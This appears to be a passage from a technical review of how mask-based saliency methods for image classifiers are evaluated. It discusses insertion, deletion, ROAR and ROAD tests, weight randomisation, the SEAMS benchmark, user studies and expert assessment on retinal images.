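In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score directly to find out how informative a high score is. Their search finds five nested masks that keep between 10 and 90 per cent of the picture, and averages them into one ranking. They compared the result with eleven established methods, including extremal perturbations, on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network. A second version adds a gradient filter, similar to Wagner and colleagues', that makes the search less likely to activate features that were inactive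 in the original picture.

The last column of the table shows how much each method relies on the evidence behind the original prediction. For each photograph, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels in a late layer, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off and calculated how much of the score remained.

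| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion score remaining, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.130 | 0.149 | 41% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.102 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 34% |
| Direct search, unfiltered | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.207 | 82% |
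| Direct search, filtered | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.081 | 0.093 | 46% |

The unfiltered search had by far the best insertion scores, but 82 per cent of its score remained when the channels that supported the original prediction were removed, so its pixels must have produced the class largely through other features. Zhang and McMillan also ran the search on an all-black picture, targeting each of the 999 classes that ResNet-50 didn't already predict. The unfiltered search succeeded for 97 per cent of them and the filtered version for 0.1 per cent. A black picture contains no evidence for any object, so the unfiltered search had created artefacts.

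Zhang and McMillan were promoting their own filtered search, but they still provide an outside test of extremal perturbations. Extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM on insertion with VGG16 but lost to it with ResNet-50. Their deletion scores were the worst of the eleven established methods on VGG16 and tied for worst on ResNet-50. This is understandable because, in an image with two dogs, a mask can preserve the class by showing only one, while deletion requires removing both. The share of the insertion score that remained was ordinary, so there is no sign that these smooth masks work through the wrong features.

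Integrated gradients, the averaging technique that I-GOS builds on, had the best deletion scores in the table but the worst insertion scores, so a method's ranking can depend heavily on which test is used.

Zhang and McMillan warn that the channel test can rank methods but can't show that any of them is faithful, since even a good partial picture changes the network's internal activations. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that hides patches instead of switching off channels didn't separate the unfiltered search from two established methods.

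### Retraining and interpolation

A classifier may respond to the gaps in a composite as well as to the missing evidence. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to prevent this by training a new classifier on pictures with gaps.

1. The researchers compute a map for every picture in a dataset.
2. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. They train the network again on the edited pictures and measure its accuracy.
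4. They repeat the procedure with randomly chosen pixels. The further a map lowers accuracy below this control, the better it does.

Arras and colleagues object that, after retraining, the test measures a different network from the one that needs explaining. For example, if a faithful map marks the snow around polar bears and the snow is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the bear instead. Its accuracy may hardly drop, so the faithful map would get a poor result. The retrained network can also learn to predict the label from the shape of the removed regions.

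ROAR also takes a lot of computation when the method searches for each image's mask separately. At 40 seconds per image, computing masks for the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs would take one graphics processor more than a year and a half.

ROAD keeps the original classifier and fills the hidden areas with the noisy interpolation described earlier. This avoids sharp-edged grey holes and makes it harder to infer the label from the shape of the hidden areas. However, it favours scattered selections over compact ones when most of the picture is hidden.

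### Replacing the network's weights

Weight randomisation tests whether a map depends on the classifier. Researchers replace some or all of the trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map looks the same, it reflects the picture or the method rather than what the network learned. SEAMS maps changed substantially under this test. Zhang and McMillan randomised the layers one after another, starting near the output. In their sea lion example, the map lost the shape of the animal first and the fine edges later.

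A method that fails this test can't explain the trained network. Passing it is weaker evidence, especially for a mask search. The search follows the classifier's derivatives at every step, so its masks will probably change with the weights. Adversarial patterns also depend on the weights, so a mask made entirely of artefacts could pass.

### The SEAMS benchmark

In July 2026 Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with two other mask searches, iGOS++ and extremal perturbations. They also compared it with several methods based on gradients or a network's internal signals, including DAVE, a recent gradient-based method for vision transformers. The table gives average class probabilities in per cent for the transformer ViT-B/16.

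| Test | SEAMS | DAVE | iGOS++ | Extremal perturbations | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 68.1 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| ROAD, top 10% kept | 74.2 | 56.4 | 42.8 | 23.7 | 51.0 |
| ROAD, top 20% kept | 80.2 | 70.7 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 75.3 |
| ROAD, least relevant removed first | 80.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 70.4 | 83.1 |
| ROAD, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | 39.7 | 64.7 | 27.4 | 44.4 | 51.2 |
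| Seconds per picture | 49.4 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 1.2 |

In the "pixel deletion" test, the program removes the *least* relevant pixels first, up to 90 per cent of the picture, and replaces them with the average colour. A high probability is therefore good. The name is misleading because the test is closer to Petsiuk and colleagues' insertion test than to their deletion test. Trędowicz and colleagues also report an insertion test, in which SEAMS scored best with 64.9. As described, that test uses much the same composites in the opposite order, so it adds little independent support.

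SEAMS did best when the test matched its objective of preserving the output with few pixels. It also led on pixel deletion and on both fixed-size ROAD tests for a second transformer, DeiT-III-B/16. When ROAD removed the most relevant pixels first, SEAMS came fourth of ten methods on ViT-B/16. iGOS++, which optimises deletion as well as preservation, did much better, and two methods outside the table did better still, both scoring 23.2. These results don't favour SEAMS for finding which pixels are necessary to a prediction.

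ROAD gives higher scores to masks with scattered pixels, which partly explains why extremal perturbations score very low. In the control on a smaller transformer, SEAMS beat random pixels by only 7 percentage points when 10 per cent of the pixels were kept, while integrated gradients did 23 points worse than random. With 20 per cent kept, SEAMS led by 15 points, which is more convincing evidence that the mask contains useful information.

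Trędowicz and colleagues also made small adversarial changes to 100 pictures, altering only the top 5 per cent of pixels in each map. At a fixed strength, this attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 85 per cent of pictures when it altered the pixels chosen by SEAMS, and on 90 to 99 per cent when it altered those chosen by five other methods. They take this as a sign that SEAMS selects more stable evidence. But an attack should succeed more often when a map picks out the pixels that most influence the output, so it isn't clear that a lower success rate is better.

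These results come from the method's own developers. SEAMS is also slow, taking about 45 times as long as DAVE. Extremal perturbations took 40.4 seconds per picture, similar to the 33.5 seconds that Zhang and McMillan measured with a different network and graphics processor.

### Ranking a nearly binary mask

Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the tests on 100 pictures with shorter searches, and found that the longest search wasn't the best.

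| Steps | Seconds per picture | Pixel deletion | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the drop from 79.6 to 73.1 to sparser masks, which rank fewer of the pixels that the test keeps. The mask sizes support this explanation. For ViT-B/16, full searches of 2,000 steps ended with an average budget of 1.5 per cent of the picture, or about 750 of its 50,176 pixels. A test that keeps 10 per cent needs about 5,000. If the mask is nearly binary, more than 4,000 of these must be pixels with mask values near zero. The score then depends on tiny differences between those values, or on the program's tie-breaking rule if they are exactly equal.

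Another possible reason for the drop is that a short search may leave moderate values scattered across the picture, and scattered pixels suit ROAD's interpolation. The table is consistent with both explanations. In either case, part of the score comes from pixels that a finished mask wouldn't mark, and choosing the number of steps by this score would end the search too early.

The benchmark also didn't score the masks shown in most of the paper's pictures. Each of those comes from one search of 2,000 steps, while each benchmark mask is the pixel-by-pixel median of three 500-step searches. Trędowicz and colleagues describe the benchmark masks as visibly noisier, though similar in structure. Noise spreads out the mask values, which gives a ranking test more differences to use.

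A nearly binary mask identifies one region as enough to preserve the output when the rest of the image is replaced with a certain fill. Researchers can test this by reporting the region's area and the output it preserves, for more than one fill, and comparing it with other regions of the same size. A ranking test requires a series of masks with different areas, such as the nested masks that Zhang and McMillan optimise. Without such a series, a good mask can look worse than it is. In *Why do These Match?* (2019), a study of networks that judge whether two images are similar, a mask method did worse than the alternatives on insertion and deletion but tended to mark the most compact regions, a property that neither score measures directly.

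### Do masks help people?

A faithful mask is of little use if people can't learn from it. In the user study by Shitole and colleagues described earlier, neither I-GOS's learned masks nor Grad-CAM's heatmaps made a significant difference to people's predictions. A single mask doesn't show which other parts of the picture would also have been enough for the classification, but people needed to know this for the task.

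There is otherwise little direct evidence about learned masks, and most user studies concern saliency maps in general. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 such studies from 52 publications. Their results vary widely with the task, the images and the participants, and the review concludes that these results have severely dampened early optimism.

Evidence is mixed on whether saliency maps help people predict what a classifier will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that maps significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output. But people correctly predicted only 46.9 per cent of its false positives and 36.7 per cent of its false negatives, which was worse than chance. By contrast, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* that saliency maps helped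 participants anticipate a classifier's mistakes, and helped more than example pictures did.

A map with a better faithfulness score isn't reliably more useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested how useful maps were to people on three datasets and found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure all predicted usefulness poorly. Maps helped people on two of the datasets, but on ImageNet no method helped more than the baseline. The regions highlighted for different classes also looked more alike on ImageNet. If the maps for two classes both highlight a dog's head, they show which region the classifier used but not what distinguished the classes.

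Masks have still helped researchers find faults in classifiers. For example, iGOS++ highlighted the printed characters on chest X-rays. This is a single case, and the researchers were specialists who could edit the images and retrain the network.

### Expert assessment in medicine

Trędowicz and colleagues also applied SEAMS to retinopathy of prematurity, using a private collection of 18,690 retinal photographs of 243 patients from a children's hospital in Kraków. They kept the settings they had used for ImageNet. They report that, on expert inspection, the masks followed the course, width and twisting of the blood vessels and the boundary of the area without vessels, all of which doctors examine to assess the disease.

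On the pixel-deletion test, SEAMS scored 65.9, compared with 62.8 for SmoothGrad and 58.6 to 62.2 for four other methods. The lead over SmoothGrad wasn't statistically significant, and none of the five other methods works by searching for a mask.

Trędowicz and colleagues call expert assessment particularly important for medical data, but they don't report how many experts took part or give any ratings. The REAL-X study, by contrast, reported its two radiologists' rankings.

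Experts can judge whether a marked region makes medical sense, but not whether the classifier used it. If a classifier relies on a printed character in the image, a faithful mask will mark it, and a doctor will rightly call it medically irrelevant. A poor rating can therefore mean a bad mask or a bad classifier. To find out which, researchers have to change the marked region and see whether the prediction changes.
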